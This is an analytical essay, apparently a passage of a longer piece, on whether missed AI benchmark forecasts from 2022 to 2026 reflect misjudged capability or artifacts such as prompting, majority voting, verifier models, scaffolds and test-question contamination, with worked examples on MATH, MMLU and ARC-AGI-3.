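# Whether missed AI benchmark forecasts reflect misjudged capability or benchmark artifacts

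## The missed forecasts and the possible explanations

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. Researchers built benchmarks to compare systems. Forecasters later began predicting benchmark scores because a claim such as "the best score on this test will pass 50% by June 2022" is one of the few about AI progress that people can settle without agreeing on what intelligence is. They usually predict the state of the art, which is the best score any AI system has credibly reached by a given date.

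Several of these forecasts missed by wide margins between 2022 and 2025. In the best-known misses, AI systems scored higher than forecasters had expected. Most of these systems were language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it.

People now use these misses to draw conclusions about long-range forecasts. If careful forecasters underestimated AI over one or two years, their forecasts for 2040 may need an upward correction too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats who predicts AI best as a key input for weighting long-range forecasts. But an upward correction is justified only if the scores rose because AI systems became more capable than forecasters expected. A score can also rise because someone found a better way to prompt the model, or because the test questions had leaked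 into its training data.

### The four tests

MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics contests. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes them as free-response problems, which means the system has to produce the answer, typically a number or a short expression, instead of picking it from a list. Guessing is therefore almost never successful. In 2021 the best system got about 7% of the problems right.

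Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, describes MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* as a set of multiple-choice exams at high-school, college and professional level. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% and only higher scores are informative. QuALITY is also multiple-choice, but its questions are about passages of several thousand words, and a reader who only skims the passage will get many of them wrong.

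The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students solve six new problems with written proofs. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY keep the same questions from year to year, which makes them convenient for tracking progress but also gives the questions time to spread into training data.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

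A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), followed in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on earlier short-range questions, and 89 experts from various fields. They explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and could revise them until October 31, 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published later by the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened. In the table, "domain experts" are participants who answered questions within their own field, here AI.

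| Test | Contest | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | Score of 12.7% | Score of 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | Score of 57.1% | Score of 67.5% |
| MATH | XPT | Chance given to the outcome: superforecasters 9.3%, domain experts 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
| MMLU | XPT | Superforecasters 7.2%, domain experts 25% | Higher score than expected |
| QuALITY | XPT | Superforecasters 20.1%, domain experts 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
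| IMO gold | XPT | Superforecasters 2.3%, domain experts 8.6% | Gold-level result in July 2025 |

The Hypermind rows show the forecast miss, which is the resolved value (the number used for final scoring) minus the forecast. The miss was 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU. The XPT rows instead show how much probability a group had placed on the outcome. A low probability is not necessarily a bad forecast, since someone who spreads their belief evenly over ten possible ranges gives each only 10%.

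The XPT's three benchmark questions probably concern scores at the end of 2024, though descriptions of the tournament differ. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 38 questions it has scored had resolved by mid-2025, which could mean scores as of June 2025 but may only be when the Institute could settle the whole batch. Steinhardt, who compared his own forecasts with the tournament's in 2023, wrote that its questions covered only 2024 and 2030. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives 2024 as the short-run horizon, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reproduces a neighbouring question about computing costs at "the end of 2024, 2030, 2050". The exact date makes little difference for MATH, because the best score by January 2025 was already 94.8% according to Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021),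 and another six months could have added a few points at most.

That 94.8% also gives a rough measure, in points, of how far off the XPT's MATH forecasts were. According to Steinhardt, the tournament's AI experts ended with a median forecast of 80% for 2024, about 15 points too low. In the opening round, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile at 55%, meaning they saw a one-in-twenty chance of a higher score. The actual score was almost 40 points above that. The superforecasters' later forecasts were much higher because Google's Minerva model had since raised the record from 7% to 50%.

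The four XPT outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a single development, language models improving faster than expected, would raise scores on all four tests. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the domain experts, but this treats the outcomes as independent and so overstates the evidence against the forecasters. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI domain experts answered the tournament's questions about AI timelines. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, one person could have noticeably shifted the experts' probabilities.

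The table is a list of famous failures, and forecasters have also overestimated progress. On another of Hypermind's four benchmarks, which measures image recognition under deliberate interference, systems fell somewhat short of the 2022 forecast. For MATH in June 2023, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a crowd median of 76.3% against a result of 69.6%. On QuALITY, whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on the version of the question. elifland (2022), in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, asked Metaculus users about the harder part of the test, under a marking scheme that deducts for wrong answers. The crowd forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a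 test of software repair, against a final 81%. Underestimation is therefore not a general rule, and the pattern to explain is a cluster of large underestimates, most of which date from 2021 and 2022.

### Predicting a score and judging an ability

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score of 12.7% is relying on a belief about what AI systems will be able to do and on assumptions, often unstated, about how developers will test their systems and which results will count. Discussions of missed forecasts often fail to distinguish between predicting the score badly and misjudging what AI could do.

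If test questions leak into a model's training data, a forecaster can be wrong about the score but nearly right about the model's ability. Suppose a forecaster expects a top score of 60% and the actual top score is 80%, but the winning model was trained on many of the questions and their answers, and scores only 62% on new questions of the same difficulty. The forecaster was off by 20 points on the score but by only 2 on ability.

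A forecast can also match the official score even when the judgment behind it was poor. The official MATH record for June 2023 was 69.6%. A reader noted under Steinhardt's post that, within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs had reached 84.3%. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, replied that the questions assumed no access to a calculator. With one, the commenter said, a contestant can try a thousand answers by brute force, so the score reflects skill at writing a small script. A forecast of 70% would look accurate under the no-calculator rule but far too low without it. The fair verdict depends on whether the forecast was about mathematical reasoning or about what a person could do with the software, and forecasters rarely specified which they meant.

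Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five Olympiad problems solved by systems from Google and OpenAI were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth, which both failed, was far harder. If so, the gold medal was weak evidence of progress in the months before it. But if AI systems could already solve problems of that difficulty before July 2025, a forecaster who gave gold a 2.3% chance in 2022 had underestimated those earlier systems too.

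### An accounting of the miss

The candidate explanations fit into one sum:

miss = unforeseen capability + elicitation + contamination + effects of the resolution rule

with the whole limited by the ceiling, the highest score that anyone can attain on the test. Each term covers only what the forecaster had not already allowed for. A forecaster who expected better prompting to add five points, and saw it add eight, has an elicitation term of three.

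Unforeseen capability is the part of a miss that comes from models being better than forecast at what the test is meant to measure, and it is negative when they are worse. Elicitation is everything people do to improve a trained model's score without retraining it, such as changing the prompt, allowing repeated attempts, providing tools or adding computing time. It normally raises the score, as does contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. The resolution rule, which fixes the outcome a question is scored against, can raise or lower that outcome. Hypermind's rule for MMLU, as Metaculus reproduces it, excluded models that developers had specifically trained on MMLU data, which lowers the record, but accepted results from models the public could not use, which raises it. The resolution date can also affect the size of a miss. The 50.3% result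 on MATH appeared on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved, and a one-day delay would have removed most of the 37.6-point miss.

The terms in the sum are hard to separate cleanly. Steinhardt tried a split of this kind for the rise in the MATH record between 2022 and 2023, which he put at 18 points. He credited about 6 points to the newer model being larger and better trained, and about 8 to further training on step-by-step solutions. The OpenAI researchers who did that training said they wanted to teach the model a format and no new skills. Their purpose was therefore elicitation, but the training changed the model, so those 8 points do not count as elicitation under the definition above. People who agree on all the facts could still classify nearly half of the gain differently.

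Adding up the separate effects of each cause also gives the wrong total when scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. In an invented example, the forecast is 80% and the ceiling is 97%. A better model with the old prompts would score 92%, the old model with better prompts would score 90%, and the better model with better prompts scores 95%. Measured separately, the model adds 12 points and the prompts add 10, for a total of 22, but the forecast missed by only 15. An analyst who counts the model first credits it with 12 of those points and the prompts with 3. An analyst who counts the prompts first credits them with 10 and the model with 5. Capability's share of the miss is therefore either 80% or 33%, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives the model 8.5 points and the prompts 6.5, but this is only a reasonable convention.

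Converting scores to log-odds helps somewhat. For a score p and a ceiling K, ln(p / (K − p)) grows without limit as p approaches K, so equal steps in log-odds produce smaller and smaller gains in points near the ceiling. With K at 100%, a step of 1 raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%. A six-point gain from 90% may therefore reflect as much improvement as a 23-point gain from 50%, and a small miss near the ceiling may hide a large error about ability.

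Some interactions arise for reasons other than scores bunching near the maximum. Prompting a model to write out its steps helps little if the model can't carry them out. The effect of contamination shrinks as ability grows, because a leaked answer raises the score only on a question the model would otherwise have got wrong. If a model can solve a share a of the questions without leaked answers, and has memorised the answers to a share l that are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is a + l(1 − a). With a fifth of the test leaked, contamination adds 10 points for a model that can solve half the questions and 2 points for one that can solve nine in ten.

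### Faulty forecasting

These explanations assume that the recorded forecasts accurately reflected what forecasters believed and that those beliefs were reasonable. Both assumptions may be wrong. A participant in both contests recalled, in a comment on Steinhardt's post, that Hypermind's interface had limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, and suspected that displaying current scores led less informed people to lower their forecasts. The limit could explain why the results fell outside the forecast ranges, but it is a weaker explanation for a central forecast of 12.7%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool that had no such limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

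The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 scored XPT questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributed this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. MATH scores fit neither description, and assuming no change from 2021 would have given a forecast of about 7% for June 2022, worse than the crowd's.

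MMLU provides better evidence that method mattered. According to Steinhardt, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record in June 2023. Its score fell at the 66th percentile of the forecast he had registered in July 2022, but far outside the range of the Hypermind forecasters, who had a month longer to think. Steinhardt had remarked at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from combining two published techniques. Any leaked questions, the ceiling and the choice of record were the same for both forecasts, so none of them can explain the gap.

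## Prompting, repeated sampling, tools and scaffolds

The same trained model can get very different scores depending on how people test it. In 2023, researchers reported MATH scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 ranging from 42% to 84%, largely because some let it write out its reasoning, run programs and try each problem several times. New testing methods usually raise the record, so a forecaster who overlooks them will tend to predict scores that are too low.

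### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If a tester enters only a contest problem, the model might continue with a second problem or a guess. Testers therefore put a few solved problems before the new one, so that the most likely continuation is a solution in the same format. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested Google's Minerva on MATH with the same four solved problems before every question.

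The solved examples can show only the final answers or all of the working. Showing the working, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, usually leads the model to write out its own steps before it answers. A model produces text in small pieces (tokens), and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A problem that takes five calculations is hard to answer in one go, but a model that writes the calculations down can use each result in the next calculation. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4 at 42.2% on MATH, and at 50.4% with chain-of-thought prompting.

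*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent comparison of several companies' models, found slightly worse MMLU results with chain-of-thought prompting, probably because most MMLU questions test knowledge and need little reasoning. It also found that Google's Gemini Pro chose option D far too often. This kind of bias lowers a model's score on questions it may well be able to answer, so a poorly designed test can understate ability.

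### Majority voting

In an ordinary test, the model always picks the most likely next token, which gives one fixed solution per problem. Testers can also have it sample at random from the likely tokens, so that repeated attempts differ. In majority voting, they collect many of these solutions, compare only the final answers, and submit the most common one.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and each of six different wrong answers in 10%. If it makes three attempts and submits the most common answer, the right answer wins outright when it comes up at least twice, which has a probability of 35.2%. There is also a 36% chance that the three attempts give the right answer and two different wrong ones. Picking at random from that tie succeeds a third of the time, which adds 12% and brings the total to 47.2%. Five attempts give about 60%, and with 64 the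 right answer is practically certain to win, although the model is still wrong in most of its individual attempts.

Voting works here because the wrong answers are scattered. On another problem, the model might give the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Voting over 64 attempts would then cut the chance of success from 30% to about 3%. On a test split equally between these two kinds of problem, voting would raise the expected score from 35% to about 52%. Voting therefore raises a benchmark score as long as the model's most common answer is right more often than its average attempt.

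The gain from voting has a limit, because extra attempts only make it clearer which answer the model favours. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a tester needs up to 4/(p₁ − p₂)² attempts to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. That is 64 attempts for a gap of 25 percentage points and 1,600 for a gap of 5 points. But few problems have such a small gap, and on MATH 64 attempts already gave 97% of the accuracy that a very large number would.

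### How Minerva reached 50%

Google made Minerva by training PaLM, its general language model, further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues did this at three model sizes and tested each one before the extra training, after it, and with voting. Their MATH scores make it possible to separate the sources of the improvement:

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training (Minerva) | Minerva with voting |
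|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, set the previous published record of 6.9%. Of the 43.4-point rise to 50.3%, 1.9 points came from replacing GPT-2 with the largest PaLM, 24.8 from mathematical training, and 16.7 from voting over 64 attempts.

Size looks unimportant in this split only because it is counted before the mathematical training. Going from the smallest to the largest model adds 7.3 points without that training and 19.5 with it. Even 19.5 probably understates the effect of size, since the largest model saw only 26 billion tokens in the extra training, while the smallest saw 164 billion. Mathematical text still made the biggest difference. The smallest Minerva, with about a sixtieth of the parameters, beat the largest PaLM by more than 5 points on single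 attempts.

Voting accounts for 38% of the total gain in percentage points, but 27% in log-odds, which correct for how much harder or easier it is to gain a point at different levels. The log-odds share is smaller because voting doubled the odds of a right answer, raising accuracy from 33.6% to 50.3%, while mathematical training had multiplied the odds by more than five.

Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 12.7% for June 2022. Minerva beat that by 37.6 points, and would still have beaten it by 20.9 without voting. Voting therefore accounts for at most 44% of the miss, assuming the rest of Minerva's test stayed the same. The forecasters had little chance of foreseeing the method, because the papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for step-by-step solutions and for voting came out between December 2021 and March 2022, after the forecasts were made in August 2021. Researchers were already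 sampling many attempts at writing computer programs when the forecasts were made, so a forecaster could have allowed for something similar in mathematics, but without knowing how much it would add.

The old record of 6.9% understated what models could do by mid-2022. In the same study, the researchers also tested davinci-002, the latest model that OpenAI then offered to the public, and it scored 19.1% without voting. That was already well above the forecast, but the published record was still 6.9% because nobody had reported a full test of a similar model.

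### A second model that ranks the solutions

Voting discards many right answers. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with voting, but for 84.5% of the problems at least one of its 256 attempts ended in the right answer. Some of those attempts reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still exceed 68% without them. A tester who could recognise good solutions would therefore gain about 25 points over voting.

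The model's own confidence is of little use for choosing among its attempts. Picking the attempt to which Minerva gave the highest probability scored 23.8%, barely better than the 21.8% for one random attempt. Researchers have had more success with a separate model trained to judge solutions. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) combines such a model with voting. It weights each solution's vote by the estimated probability that the solution is correct, so three solutions with high estimates can outvote five with low ones.

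Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a much stronger judge at OpenAI. They paid people to mark each step of a solution as good, bad or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. The judge learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities. A ten-step solution with 95% for every step gets 0.60. If one step drops to 10% and the other nine stay at 95%, the score falls to 0.06.

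A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems. Choosing the most common answer by vote gave 69.6%, the figure that Steinhardt used as the June 2023 record, while choosing the solution that a judge model ranked highest gave 78.2%. GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about twice in 1,860. That was too few to win a vote, but the judge ranked a correct solution first.

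The judge had learned from MATH problems, but its skill at judging solutions carried over to exams it had not seen. Lightman and colleagues tested it on recent science and mathematics exams, published after the model's main training data had been collected, with 100 attempts per question. Choosing answers with the judge gave 72.9% correct, compared with 61.3% for voting. This difference of 11.6 points was larger than the 8.6 points on MATH, and it reached 20 points on questions from American mathematics competitions.

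Whether a ranking model counts as elicitation is debatable. The model that solves the problems stays the same, but the system now includes a second model trained on 800,000 human judgments about mathematics, whereas voting adds no such knowledge. The 8.6-point gain therefore comes partly from what the system has learned.

### The 18 points between 2022 and 2023

Minerva's 50.3% and GPT-4's 69.6% both relied on majority voting. The later test used many more attempts, but since voting levels off, this can't have added much. Voting therefore explains a large part of the jump in the 2022 record and almost none of the next one. Steinhardt's estimate of where the later gain came from has five parts:

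- 5 points from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and the amount of training data
- 2 points from more training data overall
- 8 points from training the model on its own successful step-by-step solutions
- minus 1 point from less additional training on mathematical text

The first three add up to 11 points for a larger and better-trained model. His 2022 reasoning had implied the 6 points mentioned earlier for the same factor, and he raised the figure after looking at the result.

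These numbers are guesses, as Steinhardt says. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, so he could not calculate the first three. He based the 8 points on a different model's result on GSM8K, an easier test made up of school word problems, where similar training had raised the score from 74% to 82%. The parts also add up to about one point less than the full 19.3-point difference between the two scores.

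The 8 points show how training can build the effect of a prompting method into a model. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 solve MATH practice problems using worked examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. The model then wrote in the desired format without the examples. To count elicitation separately, a forecaster would have to know which training of this kind a company had done.

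### Running code

Language models make arithmetic mistakes that a calculator wouldn't. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model had solved and the smallest Minerva model had not. The smallest model had made calculation errors in 70 of them and reasoning errors in 82. Most of the calculation errors should disappear if a model can write a short program and read its output.

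Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that runs its own programs, on MATH, and it scored 69.7%. They then added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to check its answer with code. If the check failed, the model could revise its solution and check again. This raised the score to 73.5%. When they also took 16 attempts per problem and held a vote that gave more weight to answers that had passed the check, the score rose to 84.3%.

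The check helped only when it used code. When asked to verify its answers in words, the model scored 69.3%, slightly worse than with no check. Answers that passed the code check were right about 96% of the time, which is why their votes deserved extra weight. Geometry scores gained only 0.6 points from the check.

The rise from 50.4% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting to 69.7% for Code Interpreter overstates the effect of code, because Code Interpreter was a newer version of GPT-4 and may have been better at mathematics even without code. Varying the prompt on the newer version alone gives a cleaner comparison. Allowing one block of code instead of none raised the score by 6.9 points, and allowing unlimited code runs raised it further, because the model could see and correct its errors.

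Both steps from 69.7% to 84.3% are elicitation in the strict sense, because they use the same model with a longer prompt and more attempts. Together they add 14.6 points, close to what voting added for Minerva.

### Two ways of testing Gemini Ultra on MMLU

According to Steinhardt, GPT-4 set the MMLU record that stood at the end of June 2023, 86.4%, with five worked examples and no chain of thought. Elaborate testing methods therefore cannot explain why Hypermind's forecasters were so far off that year.

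Prompting and sampling mattered much more half a year later, when Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.0% against 89.8%. In Google's unusual procedure, the model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer counted. Otherwise, the team discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without reasoning. The team chose the required level of agreement by trying different values on a separate set of MMLU questions.

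Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers alone and 85.0% with a plain vote over the 32 chains of thought, so nearly all of the gain came from switching between the two ways of answering. This makes sense if chain of thought helps on some MMLU questions and hurts on others, and the chains tend to disagree when it hurts.

The Google team tested GPT-4 both ways. With direct answers, GPT-4 led by 0.2 points, 84.2% to 84.0%. With the more elaborate procedure, it rose only to 87.3% and trailed by 2.7 points. The choice of method therefore determined which company held the record and whether any model had passed the level of human experts.

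Other methods have also had uneven effects on MMLU. Minerva's score on the science and mathematics questions rose from 63.9% to 75.0% when researchers replaced direct answers with chain-of-thought reasoning and voting. On the same subjects, GPT-4 Code Interpreter gained only 0.2 points from checking and voting, since it already scored 86.8%. A forecaster could not have applied the same allowance for better testing to every model.

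### Are these gains artifacts?

Minerva's scores of 33.6% and 50.3% came from the same model, so the extra 16.7 points seem to reflect the test rather than the model. This is the case for calling such gains artifacts. But if the model's ability was the same in both tests, at least one of the scores misrepresents it. That could as easily be the lower score, just as a test that allowed five seconds per answer would understate a good mathematician's ability.

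A method that anyone can apply is part of what the system can do. A person with a mathematics problem can run Minerva 64 times and take the most common answer without knowing the solution. The 50.3% score on MATH suggests they would be right about half the time on similar problems. The 84.5% figure counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Reporting it as a MATH score would create an artifact, because the person would need to know the right answer to pick it out.

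That objection does not apply when a solution is easy to check. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Any proposed solution can be checked with simple arithmetic, so it is fair to count a puzzle as solved if one of many attempts succeeds. Voting did no better than a single attempt, partly because a Countdown puzzle often has several correct solutions, which split the vote.

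One useful way to sort the methods is by whether their gains would carry over to tasks their inventors had not seen. Voting does well by this standard. It raised Minerva's score from 58.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 17.6% to 30.8% on university science problems, and *Llemma* (2023) used the same method on its own openly available mathematical model. Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare, so it would help little with essays or full proofs. The OpenAI judge also does well, given its results on the recent exams. Gemini's procedure is harder to classify. A tester could set an agreement threshold for another multiple-choice exam, but the Google team had tuned theirs on MMLU questions, and the procedure raised GPT-4's score by only half as much.

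Some gains come only from changes in marking. Minerva's scores rose by about a point when Lewkowycz and colleagues added software that recognises equivalent answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3. The increase corrected an error in the earlier scores and did not reflect an improvement in the model.

Cost is a better objection to counting these gains in full. Sixty-four attempts cost roughly 64 times as much as one, and 1,860 attempts are too expensive for most uses. *Llemma* reports no voting results for two of the models it compares because the team lacked the computing power. A record set with 1,860 attempts is fair to use in forecasting when AI can solve a problem at all, but it gives too early a date for when AI will be cheap enough to replace some kind of work.

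Most of the voting gain on MATH was therefore a real improvement in what people could do with AI. Forecasters in 2021 missed it because they did not foresee a new way of using models. This was still a mistake about AI progress, but it differs from underestimating the models themselves. The difference matters for later forecasts because voting could produce its jump only once, whereas larger models and better training data kept adding points in the following year.

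### Two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

The testing method still matters for much newer systems, and the difference now often lies in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games in which the AI system gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The organisation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds in September 2026, and the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

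The scaffolds differ in what they carry over between the many requests that the model receives during a game. The Standard scaffold keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the history when that gets too long.

The higher score also cost less to produce, at $19,000 against $26,000, so greater spending on computing does not explain it. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reports that in the runs where both scaffolds succeeded, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

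The adapter handles memory in general and contains no knowledge specific to the games, so its gain is not an artifact by the standard used above. A customer who uses Astra with these features also benefits on other long tasks. But many news reports compared scores from different scaffolds. They set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard scaffold, and TNW acknowledged doing the same. With the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still 54.9 points higher than Sol.

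If the new model is counted first, it thus accounts for 60% of the 92.1-point rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, and the adapter accounts for 40%. The split changes if the memory features are counted first. OpenAI had already tried them on the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If the tripling started from 7.8%, that model would have reached about 23%, so the memory features would account for only 17% of the rise and the new model for 83%. The second split is rough because OpenAI measured the tripling with its own scaffold, but the new model accounts for most of the rise in both orders.

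## Test questions leaked into training data

Leaked test questions raise a model's score without helping users, whose problems are not on the test, so contamination makes progress look faster than it is. A better prompt or a majority vote also raises the score, but users can apply those methods to their own problems.

### How questions leak

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where people store benchmark problems with their official solutions. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people also copy new benchmarks into discussion forums and other datasets soon after release. A developer who removes the original file can still train on the copies.

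The problems in MATH come from American school contests, so they were public before the benchmark existed. A model's training data may include a reworded version of a problem, or the problem with a forum user's solution instead of the official one, and a search for exact copies would miss both. Developers also train on synthetic problems written by another model, and a synthetic problem based on a test question can pass on that question's method or even its answer. Scores can rise even if no test question enters the training data, because developers may try several versions of a model and release the one that does best on the test.

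Practice on similar problems is legitimate, and MATH includes training problems that anyone may use, separate from its test problems. The practice should teach a model something that also works on problems it has not seen. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *MATH-Perturb* that MetaMath-13B, a small mathematical model, had learned very little that did. It solved 32.3% of a set of hard training problems but only 5.2% of the hard test problems. When the researchers made small changes to the training problems, its score on them fell to 7.3%. Training on these problems was within the rules, but a model that had trained on leaked test questions would likewise score much higher on the original test than on a slightly changed version.

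### How much a leak adds

The effect of a leak depends on three quantities:

observed score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

If a share c of the test leaked, and the model's accuracy is m on the leaked questions and a on questions it has not seen, the leak adds c × (m − a) to its score. This increase is small if the model can already solve most of the questions.

The formula also gives the size of leak that would explain a missed forecast. For MATH in June 2022, the forecast was 12.7% and the result 50.3%. Suppose the forecasters were exactly right about ability, so that a is 12.7%, and the model had memorised every leaked answer perfectly, so that m is 100%. Then:

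c = (50.3 − 12.7) / (100 − 12.7) = 43%

For a leak to explain Minerva's score, the model would have to have perfectly memorized about 2,150 of the 5,000 test problems, or 43%, from its training data. If it got only 80% of the leaked problems right, that share would rise to 56%. Majority voting accounts for part of the score, so a leak might only need to explain the 33.6% that Minerva reached with single attempts. That would still require perfect memorization of 24% of the test.

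### Ways to detect a leak

People with access to the training data can search it for test questions. The simplest search, for long runs of identical words, misses reworded questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including a sample of MATH, and looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

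Outsiders can usually access only the model, not its training data. They can give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it continues with the exact wording of the rest. If it does so for many questions, it has almost certainly trained on them. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the questions didn't leak, because the model may have learned the answers from reworded copies.

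Another method is to change the numbers in a question so that the memorised answer is wrong. The new numbers can also make the question harder, so a drop in the score may have nothing to do with memory. Writing a new test avoids this problem if it closely matches the original in type and difficulty. The difference between the scores on the original and new tests is then a direct estimate of c × (m − a).

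### The memorization checks on Minerva

Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for leaks in three ways, using the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva. First, they took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's attempts agreed most, expecting memorised answers to be among them, and searched for them in the mathematical web pages in the training data. They read the 250 passages that matched best, many of them from homework-help sites, and found none of the 100 problems. Finding no leaks among 100 random problems would mean that the leaked share of the whole test is probably below 3%. The result is more reassuring here because these were the problems most likely to have leaked, not a random sample.

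The researchers also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and found that it did not do clearly better on the original versions. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a leak large enough to explain the missed forecast should have been obvious. This version of Minerva scored 43.4% with voting. If its true accuracy had been 12.7%, about four-fifths of its correct answers, or 16 of the 20, would have come from memory. The model should have failed most of those 16 once the numbers changed.

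In the last check, the researchers compared the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 attempts came very close to the official wording. Most of these solutions were short, so some may have matched by chance. Even if all 160 problems had leaked, they would have added only 2.8 points to a true accuracy of 12.7%. Excluding the closely matching attempts hardly changed the score.

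The largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, set the record. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that larger models memorise more, but this one had fewer chances to memorise than the 62-billion-parameter version. The collection of mathematical web pages and scientific papers contained 38.5 billion tokens. The smaller model trained on 109 billion tokens, enough to go through the collection nearly three times, while the largest trained on 26 billion, at most about two-thirds of it.

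The search also left out the scientific papers and the general text on which Google had trained PaLM, Minerva's starting point. The papers are unlikely to contain school contest problems. The largest PaLM, which was trained on the general text, scored only 8.8% on MATH, so it could have recited the answers to at most 8.8% of the test. Minerva's mathematical training may have enabled it to use memorised answers that PaLM could not, but this seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale. If Minerva's true accuracy were 12.7%, perfectly memorising 8.8% of the test would add 7.7 points, leaving about 30 points of the miss unexplained.

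Newer questions also provide some evidence. The largest Minerva model scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, and the example question that Lewkowycz and colleagues print is from May 2022, a month before they published. The exam and MATH may differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that depended on memorised contest answers would have done badly on the exam. Together, these checks suggest that leaks added at most a few points to the 2022 record.

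### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

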